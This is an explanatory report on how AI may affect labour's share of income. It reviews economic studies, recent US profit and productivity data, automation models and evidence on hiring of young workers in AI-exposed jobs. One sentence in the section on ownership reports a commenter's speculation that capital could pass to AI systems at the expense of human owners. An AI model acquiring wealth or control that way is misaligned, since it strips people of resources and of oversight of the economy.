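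The effect of a fall in labour's share on living standards therefore depends greatly on its cause. Karabarbounis and Neiman used their model to compare two equal falls, one caused by cheaper investment goods and the other by firms raising their prices further above cost. The typical household was much better off after the first and slightly worse off after the second. That household receives income from both work and capital, so someone who lives only on wages would do worse than it in either case.

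### When could AI raise labour's share?

AI that helps people work instead of replacing them can still lower labour's share of income. Take the earlier example of income split 50:50 with an elasticity of 0.8, and suppose AI doubles what each worker can do while the amount of capital stays the same. It is as if firms had hired twice as many people to share the same machines. Machines become scarce relative to labour and earn more, so labour's share falls to about 45.7%, even though pay rises by 27%. Labour's share would rise only if the elasticity were above 1, meaning that capital and labour are easy to substitute. Cheap capital lowers labour's share under that same condition.

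A more promising possibility is that AI lets more people do expert work. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. These mechanics need specific training and federal certification, and earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. One tool guides untrained people through an inspection, so the airline no longer needs trained mechanics. The other helps a trained mechanic by analysing photographs and diagnostic data, suggesting tests, filling in paperwork and generating realistic faults for practice. Both tools help the airline maintain its planes, but only the second makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

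Autor and his co-authors think AI will more often be useful in the second way, because it makes mistakes. An automated system has to be right nearly all the time, but an adviser can be wrong more often and still be useful if its user has the expertise to judge the advice. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. An airline that needs a mechanic to catch the software's errors today may not need one once those errors are rare.

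There is some evidence that AI narrows differences in skill. Barr described an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the average time by 40% and improved quality by 18%. The people who had done worst without it gained the most. These were short writing assignments, so the result may not carry over to jobs where mistakes take months to appear.

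Narrower differences in skill don't necessarily raise labour's share of income. If AI lets nurses do part of a doctor's job, nurses may earn more, while doctors may earn less because their skills are less scarce. The work has moved between workers, so labour's share of tasks is unchanged. That share would be higher than otherwise if nurses took on work that machines would have done. Labour's share of income could also rise if cheaper care led people to spend more on it, provided that care providers pay out a larger share of their income in wages than the businesses where people would otherwise have spent the money. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat technology that levels expertise as having mixed effects on workers.

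They consider technology unambiguously good for workers only when it creates new tasks requiring human expertise. In the earlier example, if people gained six new tasks in place of six that machines did, labour's share would return from 54% to 60%. Computers took over much clerical work but also created jobs in app development, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. AI could also create jobs, as long as it leaves new tasks that people can do better or more cheaply than AI.

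Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that the market will produce enough AI of this kind. Leading firms expect to earn more from tools that automate expertise than from tools that make it more valuable, and many AI researchers see building machines that exceed all human abilities as the highest goal of their field.

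## Has AI already lowered labour's share?

The most direct studies of AI and labour's share use data that end before firms took up generative AI, and they disagree about whether the effect is negative or positive. Labour's share in the US has fallen further since. But productivity growth has not sped up as AI use spread, and profits have risen sharply even in industries that have little to do with AI. So the replacement of workers with AI probably explains little of the recent fall.

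### AI patents in Europe

In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) followed 273 regions from 2000 to 2017. They counted the AI patents filed by applicants in each region, gave older patents less weight, and divided the total by the number of workers. They then compared each region with its own past, removing changes common to all regions and adjusting for investment, research spending and output per worker.

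Labour's share fell more where AI patents grew faster. Each 1% increase in patents per worker was associated with a fall of 0.005% to 0.016% in labour's share. Minniti and colleagues multiply this by 100 and report a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% for every doubling, but their equation implies 0.35% to 1.1%. Since labour's share averaged 52%, that is about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, a column by the same researchers and David Bloom covering 238 regions in 21 countries, makes the effect look larger by giving the 0.5 to 1.6 as percentage points.

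They estimate that AI lowered labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period. Even this is probably too high, because they converted a percentage fall into points by dividing by the labour share when they should have multiplied by it. Multiplying gives 0.03 to 0.08 points.

It is also unclear what the patents measure. The typical region had fewer than one AI patent per million workers, so doubling the number would add less than one per million. That seems too few inventions to change a region's wages directly, and the patents may instead mark places where software companies were growing. They also show where companies developed AI, which may not be where people used it. If a company in Munich patents software that replaces clerks in Lisbon, the patent counts towards Munich.

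AI patents were associated with a lower labour share whether or not the researchers adjusted for the share of jobs in manufacturing. Other patents were associated with a higher labour share before that adjustment, which suggests that AI differs from other innovation, but with a lower one after it.

For 2010 to 2017, they also split labour's share by education. A 1% increase in AI patents was associated with a fall of about 0.03% in the income shares of workers with high and medium levels of education, and 0.02% for those with the least. The first two groups kept their shares of employment, so the researchers concluded that lower pay was responsible. However, they estimated local pay by education from national figures for each industry, so the split partly reflects which industries a region had. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI reduced the wage costs of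 highly skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7%.

The patents cover technologies such as speech recognition, image recognition and shopping recommendations, but not large language models, so the study doesn't measure the effects of generative AI.

### Annual reports in China

Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, found the opposite among companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2008 and 2022. They counted how often each company used any of 221 AI terms in the management discussion section of its annual report. When a company used these terms more often, it tended to spend a larger share of its revenue on staff.

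They report that a 10-percentage-point rise in AI intensity raises labour's share by 2.3 points, a large effect given an average share of only 13%, but their results don't support this. They measure AI intensity as the logarithm of one plus the number of times a company mentions AI. A one-unit rise on this scale, for example from no mentions to about two, goes with an increase of 0.23 points in labour's share. An increase of 2.3 points would take ten units, and the highest value in the data is 4.5, or about 92 mentions. A 10% rise in mentions goes with an increase of only about 0.02 points.

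The average is low because revenue includes the cost of materials. When Zhu and colleagues instead divided pay by income after the cost of materials, the effect was still positive, at 0.38 points per unit.

The use of patents in one study and annual reports in the other can't be the main reason the Chinese and European results differ, because Zhu and colleagues also tried counting AI patents and got almost the same result. The two measures do capture different things. A patent shows that a company invented something, while a mention in an annual report may mean that the company uses AI, sells it, or wants to impress investors. The list of terms searched for in the reports also includes "virtual reality" and "pet robot".

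The difference between a company and a region may matter more. The Chinese companies that mentioned AI more often hired more technical and research staff, while the number of production, sales and finance workers barely changed. That raises a company's spending on pay. A region also includes competitors that lose business and customers that use the AI to save on staff, so its labour share can fall even if labour's share rises at the companies developing AI.

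Causation could also run the other way, since a company that hires engineers for other reasons will have more AI to write about. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting each company's AI use from two outside factors: how often similar local companies mentioned AI, and whether its city had been a treaty port, opened to foreign trade under the Qing dynasty. The estimated effect became eleven times larger but only weakly significant. Former treaty ports may differ from other cities in many ways that affect pay, so this test does little to rule out reverse causation.

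### Early evidence on generative AI

Newer studies of firms have looked at generative AI's effects on spending, jobs and productivity, so they give only indirect evidence about labour's share. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, more than half of whose firms had invested in AI. They found gains in labour productivity but little evidence of a near-term fall in overall employment. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected to add some. But executives' estimates of their own firms' productivity gains are a weak basis for judging whether labour's share fell.

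Freelancers may be easier to replace, because a firm can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payments data from a US expense management company to track what firms spent on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and on AI providers from 2021 to 2025. It compares firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that hadn't. This is much closer to direct evidence than counting patents. But freelance platforms account for a small part of what firms pay for work, and the savings could go to customers as well as owners.

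*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI's effects in labour force surveys and government records are modest compared with those in experiments and freelance markets. Danish records, for example, show little change in pay or hours at workplaces that adopted AI. The review suggests that firms need time to reorganise before they benefit much from the technology.

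### Why did the US share fall in 2025 and 2026?

Most of the fall in labour's share of US income since 2000 came before ChatGPT, but by one measure the fall has sped up sharply since ChatGPT's release. Employees' pay made up 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. That is an average fall of about 0.15 points a year. Over the next year, the share fell 1.8 points, to 49.6%. Revisions to the 2025 figure may account for some of that drop, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share fell only about half as much over the same year.

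Profits have grown quickly at the same time. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that they rose 23% in the year to the third quarter, to $4.42 trillion, while GDP rose 6% before adjusting for inflation. The increase in profits therefore equalled about 44% of the increase in GDP.

AI can lower labour's share before it replaces any workers, because the chip and cloud companies that supply it earn high profits. Suppose these suppliers earn 3% of an economy's income and pay 25% of that to workers, while all other businesses pay 55% of theirs. Labour's share is then 54.1%. If the suppliers' income doubles and nothing else changes, labour's share falls to 53.3%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

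Spending on data centres also raises profits temporarily, because a company that sells servers records its profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Many of the servers come from abroad, though. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. The profits of US chip designers and cloud companies lower the US labour share, but the foreign manufacturers' profits don't, because they aren't part of US income.

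**Rising profits elsewhere.** *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) compares profits by industry in 2019 and the second quarter of 2026.

| Industry | Increase in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Retail | 111% |
| Food processing | 48% |
| *GDP, before adjusting for inflation* | *54%* |

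Profits grew strongly in computers and information, as we would expect in an AI boom, but also in oil and drugs. These percentages don't show how much each industry added in dollars, since a small dollar gain can be a large percentage increase for an industry with very low profits in 2019. Still, a boom in chips can't explain why retailers' profits doubled. After-tax profits were also rising as a share of GDP long before the boom, from 5.8% in 2000 to 10.7% at the end of 2024. By Baker's figures, they then reached 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, so about three-quarters of the increase came before 2025.

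Oil prices drove up inflation in the spring and summer of 2026, which helps explain why prices rose faster than labour costs when labour's share fell to 52.8%. That part of the fall may reverse if oil gets cheaper or wages catch up.

If firms were using AI to produce much more with the same number of workers, we would expect productivity to grow faster, and in the third quarter of 2026 it seemed to. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%. These figures imply that hourly pay grew at about 2.9%, more slowly than productivity.

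Single quarters are erratic, however. Over the full year, productivity grew by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is slightly below the 2.2% average the bureau had calculated for the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, and below the 2.7% a year that Batten reports for the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. Productivity growth picked up within weeks of ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have changed the way many firms worked. The Indeed Hiring Lab sees the pickup as a recovery from a slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022.

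Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of older automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. S&P Global (2026), by contrast, calls AI a leading contributor to the fall in labour's share since the pandemic. It cites Knightley, an economist at ING, who thinks AI has raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring.

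Daco's view fits the productivity figures better, but those figures can't rule out an effect on pay. Workers who fear that AI could replace them may accept smaller raises, which would lower labour's share without making anyone more productive.

### Acemoglu's forecast

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.7% over ten years. He estimated that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early studies of chatbots at work suggested that AI would cut the total cost of such tasks by about 15%, and 15% of 4.6% is about 0.7%. Acemoglu also expected AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income, but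 to increase inequality among workers less than earlier automation had.

The productivity figures since then are compatible with Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7% rise over ten years, but also with a much larger effect. His forecast amounts to only 0.07 percentage points a year. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its data, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, a change nearly three times as large as the annual effect he predicted.

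The number of tasks he assumed firms would use AI for looks low now, given the range of tasks for which people already use Claude, although trying AI on a task doesn't mean that a firm saves money. His productivity estimate also covers only the savings from using AI. It leaves out the profits from supplying chips and computing power, which so far are easier to find in the national accounts than the savings.

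### Data that could separate the causes

Economists would need to know which firms use AI and when they started, and to link this to the firms' payrolls and accounts. They could then check whether labour's share falls after a firm adopts AI, compared with similar firms that haven't yet. Growing firms may adopt AI sooner, so the best comparisons would use differences in timing that firms didn't choose, such as a software supplier adding AI features for some customers before others. Researchers are starting to collect such records. *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, a project with new data on firms' AI adoption, received a grant in March.

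Studies of adopting firms would still miss the profits of AI suppliers and the business that competitors lose. Statisticians could measure the first by recalculating the national labour share without the chip, computer and information industries, and the second by tracking how much of each industry's income comes from firms with low labour shares. The three causes should affect these measures differently.

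| Cause | Where labour's share would fall | What would happen if data centre spending dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Firms save on labour | At firms that use AI, more than at similar firms that don't | The share would stay low while firms kept using AI |
| Chip and cloud suppliers earn more | In the national figures, but much less with those industries left out | Part of the fall would reverse |
| Profits rise for ordinary reasons | In many industries, regardless of AI use | The share would depend mainly on prices and wages |

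## What would happen to pay if AI could do almost all work?

No economy has come close to automating all its work, so economists study that case with models. In most of these models, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but pay could collapse, hold steady or keep rising. The outcome depends mainly on how fast firms build machines and whether any essential work still needs people.

### A race between automation and investment

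*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can do more demanding tasks each year, possibly until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do everything people can. Doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing too little of another.

Suppose an economy has 110 equally important tasks, 10 workers and 100 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. If machines can do 55 of the tasks, there are nearly two machines for each of those, while the 10 workers have to cover the other 55. Workers are scarce, so a worker's wage is far higher than the rent on a machine. If machines can do 100 tasks, there is one machine for each of those and one worker for each of the other 10. An extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra machine, so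 the wage equals the rent.

Pay rises at first, because workers can concentrate on fewer tasks while plentiful machines do the rest. If tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, pay peaks when machines can do about 91 tasks. By the time they can do 100, pay has fallen by about 85%, even though people still do the last ten. Pay can therefore collapse before AI can do everything.

More machines would delay the collapse. With 200 machines, workers would stay scarce until machines could do about 105 tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which makes workers less scarce, and investment, which makes them scarcer. They simulated four versions of this race. Two were based on a May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

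| Pace of automation | Pay |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rises along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some stay hard | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 as investment catches up |

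With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, a worker's pay starts at 1.40 and ends up 64% lower after the collapse, at 0.50, which is what the worker would produce without machines. In the two AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while pay stays at 0.50, so labour's share halves about every four years. Pay could rise again if AI also sped up research and made everyone more productive.

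### The cost of computing as a ceiling on pay

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long run of an economy where AI can do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. It calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and science as examples. Other work is supplementary, which might include crafts and hospitality. In the model, computers eventually do every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some types of supplementary work may still be done only by people.

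The cost of computing limits pay for both kinds of work. If AI can replicate an hour of a bookkeeper's work with $4 of computing, no employer will pay her more than $4 an hour. If replicating an hour of a potter's work would take $50 of computing, she may have no competition from AI, but she has to earn less than $50 an hour, because otherwise firms would use computers instead.

The theory of comparative advantage implies that people would still have something useful to offer, because computing power spent on one task isn't available for another. As *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out, this doesn't guarantee enough jobs or a wage people can live on. There are far fewer horses now than before the car, for example, even though horses still have some uses.

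Restrepo finds that in the long run, output grows with computing power while pay levels off. Labour's share of income can't exceed workers' share of the economy's total capacity to do work, counting both people and computers. That limit is 50% if computers can do as much work as all the workers, and 1% if they can do 99 times as much. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, a low limit on labour's share would still be a long way off, but AI may need far less for most jobs.

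Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms after AGI as before. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, and in a competitive economy they would do so if it paid better. So if workers used to earn $30 an hour and AI could do an hour of anyone's work for $4, that $4 would have to buy at least what $30 used to. People with particular skills could still earn much less than before.

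Restrepo's proof assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce, and it starts from an economy in which people produce everything without machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with plenty of machines, and their pay falls to what they would earn without any. Restrepo's guarantee therefore doesn't rule out the collapse in pay that Korinek and Suh describe. It also gives little protection to today's workers, because their pay depends on buildings and equipment that an AI-free zone would have to acquire.

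### Income would follow ownership

If nearly all income came from capital, who received it would depend on who owned the capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes concentrated over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools were of little use without extra workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages, which limited the concentration of wealth. Machines that could work without people would remove that limit.

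Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which wouldn't become much more productive. Company shares would, and the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares held by households, while the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could reach 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

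Inequality could then keep growing. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 7% a year and the other at 4%, the first will be about four times as rich as the second after 50 years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that only heavy taxes on capital could contain the inequality, although they accept that wages might be very high in absolute terms.

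Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share could fall a long way without approaching zero. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for saving rather than spending. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return after depreciation, machines have to return 33% a year, however many there already are. If the return ever drops below that, investors stop adding machines, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80% and labour's at 20% to 30%. Albrecht offers these figures as illustrations rather than estimates.

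Korinek and Suh assume that an extra machine produces half its own cost every year even when machines are extremely plentiful, which is above Albrecht's 33% threshold. Nobody knows whether real machines would produce that much. Obsolescence may also discourage investment less than Albrecht expects, because if equally capable hardware costs 30% less next year, the same savings will buy 43% more of it.

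Ownership may be less secure than Trammell and Patel assume. A reader commenting on their essay argues that rapid change would create new forms of capital that AI systems understand better than human investors do. Capital could then pass to the AI systems, and today's wealthy families would lose their share along with everyone else.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory* objects that arguments like these depend almost entirely on the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. Trammell and Patel rely on the somewhat weaker assumption that every product has a close substitute that machines can make. Some customers could still prefer a person under that assumption.

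### Customers who want a person

If enough customers insist on human performers, carers or teachers, no machine-made product is a close substitute, and labour's share of income could even rise. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell illustrates this possibility with an imaginary consumer who can get close to 10 units of satisfaction from enough machine-made goods, but never more than 1 from human services.

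Suppose there is always one unit of human services per person. People spend 12% of their income on human services when they each have two units of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five, and 99% when they have ten. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is nearly worthless, but human services, such as an evening with a good musician, are worth as much as before.

About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects AI to shift spending in the same way towards a "relational sector" of care, teaching, hospitality and crafts. On this view, labour's share of income may fall but stays substantial. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an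 AI-generated one.

That result shows that people value exclusivity less when AI made the work, but exclusivity may matter little when they choose a nurse. Imas also notes that relational occupations already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those people have their jobs because no machine can do the work yet, so the number doesn't measure how many customers would pay extra for a person to do it.

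Trammell doubts that demand for human services will be enough, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, nearly all spending would go to singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are still less than 0.6% of US GDP.

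Human services also take up customers' time, so demand for them could fall if AI gives people better ways to spend it. Even a free concert ticket is worth little to someone with something much better to do that evening. Some machine-made goods may also stay valuable however plentiful they become. An army that doubles its drones gains little if its enemy does the same, but each has to keep buying them to avoid falling behind.

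Joachim Hubmer, whom Imas and Trammell both cite, found that richer US households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive products. Labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating new uses for capital. This supports Trammell's view that the share would probably fall, but it doesn't show how far. Even if labour's share held up, most of that income might go to a few famous performers.

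### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Labour would also keep a share of income if some essential tasks always needed people, though Restrepo assumes that AI can do any work at a finite cost. As other tasks become cheap, a growing part of spending goes to those that are still slow and expensive, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". In their model, economic growth speeds up only slowly because the work that people still do limits output even after machines have taken over most tasks.

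Whether this protects labour's share depends on the pace of automation. By Korinek and Suh's numbers, investment can expand the stock of machines by up to 18% a year. If AI takes over no more than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, pay eventually grows as fast as output, so labour's share stabilises. Between 9% and 18%, pay still grows, but more slowly than output, so labour's share falls towards zero. Korinek and Suh write that it tends to one, but that contradicts their own growth rates. Above 18%, pay collapses.

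Workers who can't do the remaining tasks would not benefit. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group earns more and more while everyone else earns only what it costs to use a machine instead. High pay for the remaining experts would also give firms a strong reason to automate their work. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can replace people at some price, ever-rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build those machines.

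### Scarce land and energy

Computing power can't grow without limit if it needs land, minerals and energy that are in fixed supply. Such a limit would stop labour's share from reaching zero, but it would probably lower pay. Korinek and Suh tested this in their slowest scenario, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, by adding a fixed resource that receives 10% of income. In this version, pay peaks after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine.

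Labour's share then settles at a level that depends on how many machines there are. If machines can do the work of 99 people for every human worker, labour gets 0.9% of income, machine owners get 89.1%, and the owners of the resource get 10%. Labour would keep the 20% to 30% implied by Albrecht's figures only if people also remained hard to replace.

Restrepo accepts that scarce resources undermine his guarantee about pay, since an AI-free zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. He expects the losses to be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of both. Trammell and Patel say that natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income today, and think it could be a long time before resources become a serious constraint.

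### Slow adoption

In Korinek and Suh's main model, firms use machines for a task as soon as the technology allows. In practice, firms first have to reorganise, obtain computing power and comply with the law. While adoption is slow, labour's share can stay close to its present level, and investment has time to catch up.

Restrepo finds that the transition is gradual if computing power limits automation. Total pay rises throughout, although pay for people with a particular skill can fall for a while. If computing power is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly once AI can do the last task that only workers in that occupation could do.

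Delaying automation wouldn't by itself change where labour's share ends up, but permanently limiting it could. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that starts to slow automation in year 14 can keep pay rising indefinitely, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it. Societies might also reserve certain jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after AI was able to do everything.

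## Are fewer young people being hired in jobs exposed to AI?

Novices need a first job in an occupation before they can learn it from experts. Since late 2022, US firms have hired fewer people in their early twenties into the occupations most exposed to AI. French firms have also cut permanent hiring of young people most sharply in exposed occupations. The size of the US decline is uncertain, because the best-known estimate covers only the clients of a single payroll company, and studies of unemployment find little or no effect.

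### The Stanford payroll study

That estimate is the work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used anonymised records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They kept only the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They then divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings that GPT-4 produced in 2023, and followed employment in each group by age from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their August 2026 revision reports six findings:

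1. There is no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
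3. The gap for young workers has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.
5. Young people's employment has fallen most in occupations where AI use is mainly automating. Where use is mainly complementary, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

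The decline extends beyond a few large occupations such as software development. Only about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth employed more young people in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's, and women work in more exposed occupations at every age.

The researchers used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to compare kinds of use. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automating use (roughly the gap between an average occupation and one in the top sixth). The difference was under 4 points for people in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear link to young people's employment, but employment of workers in their forties grew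 about 2 points more in occupations with higher complementary use.

The finding on pay is less complete because the data cover only base pay. They leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed occupations, so firms could have cut these without the data showing it.

### What the 19% measures

The 19% figure compares young people's employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with their employment in the other three. From November 2022 to June 2026, it fell to 0.89 times its starting level in the exposed occupations and rose to 1.10 times in the others. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81, young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

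In November 2022, about 57% of the young workers were in the two most exposed fifths. The following figures are per 100 young workers at the start.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed occupations had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Other three fifths | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| All young workers | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Young people hold 51 jobs in exposed occupations, down from 57 in 2022. They would hold 63 if the number had grown by six instead. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%.

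This kind of gap can appear even when nobody is out of work. Suppose 100 young people would have split evenly between the two groups, but five of them become care assistants instead of customer service agents. Employment is then 10% lower in the exposed group and 10% higher in the other, which puts the exposed group 18% below the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but that count doesn't include newcomers who choose a different first job.

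The 19% also can't be compared directly with the study's better-known figures. In earlier versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 13% using data to July 2025, and later 16% using data to September. Those estimates compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. If software companies shrank while construction firms grew, for example, the old measure would remove most of the resulting difference, while the new one would include it. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four points, not the six that comparing 19% with 13% would suggest.

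The old measure has also become less reliable. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings and filled in many missing occupations, which affected about 30% of the sample. When they applied their original rules for selecting firms to the current data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was less than half as large as in August 2025 and no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth was slightly larger than before, at about 12%. The evidence that individual firms have shifted away from young workers in exposed jobs is therefore weaker than the headline figure might suggest.

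### Do ADP's clients represent the country?

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average US firm, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. The table shows the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024. A negative number means that employment grew more slowly in the most exposed fifth.

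| Sector | ADP, percentage points | Household survey, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| *All sectors* | *−13.2* | *−1.9* |

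The survey's overall figure has a 95% confidence interval from −5.9 to +2.0, so it is compatible with no gap but not with one as large as ADP's. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where much of the office work is. They differ most on schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster. The decline is also steepest in professional, information and financial services, which employ 34% of the young people in ADP's sample but about 22% of those in the survey.

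Some of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered respondents' weights in 2024. Without weights, the overall gap is 4.2 points, still only about a third of ADP's. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), acknowledges "legitimate questions" about how well the ADP results apply to the wider economy. A large decline among young office workers is well supported, but the evidence doesn't justify applying the 19% figure to every exposed occupation in the country. The survey figures also end in 2024, so they can't confirm that the gap has widened since.

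### Hiring and layoffs

ADP's records show whether employment fell because firms hired fewer people or because more people left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. Since 2022, young workers' separation rates have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. But a gap in hiring between the two groups opened after 2022.

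Separations include both quits and layoffs, so a drop in quits could hide a rise in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and co-authors, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. Still, most of the evidence points to reduced hiring rather than more layoffs.

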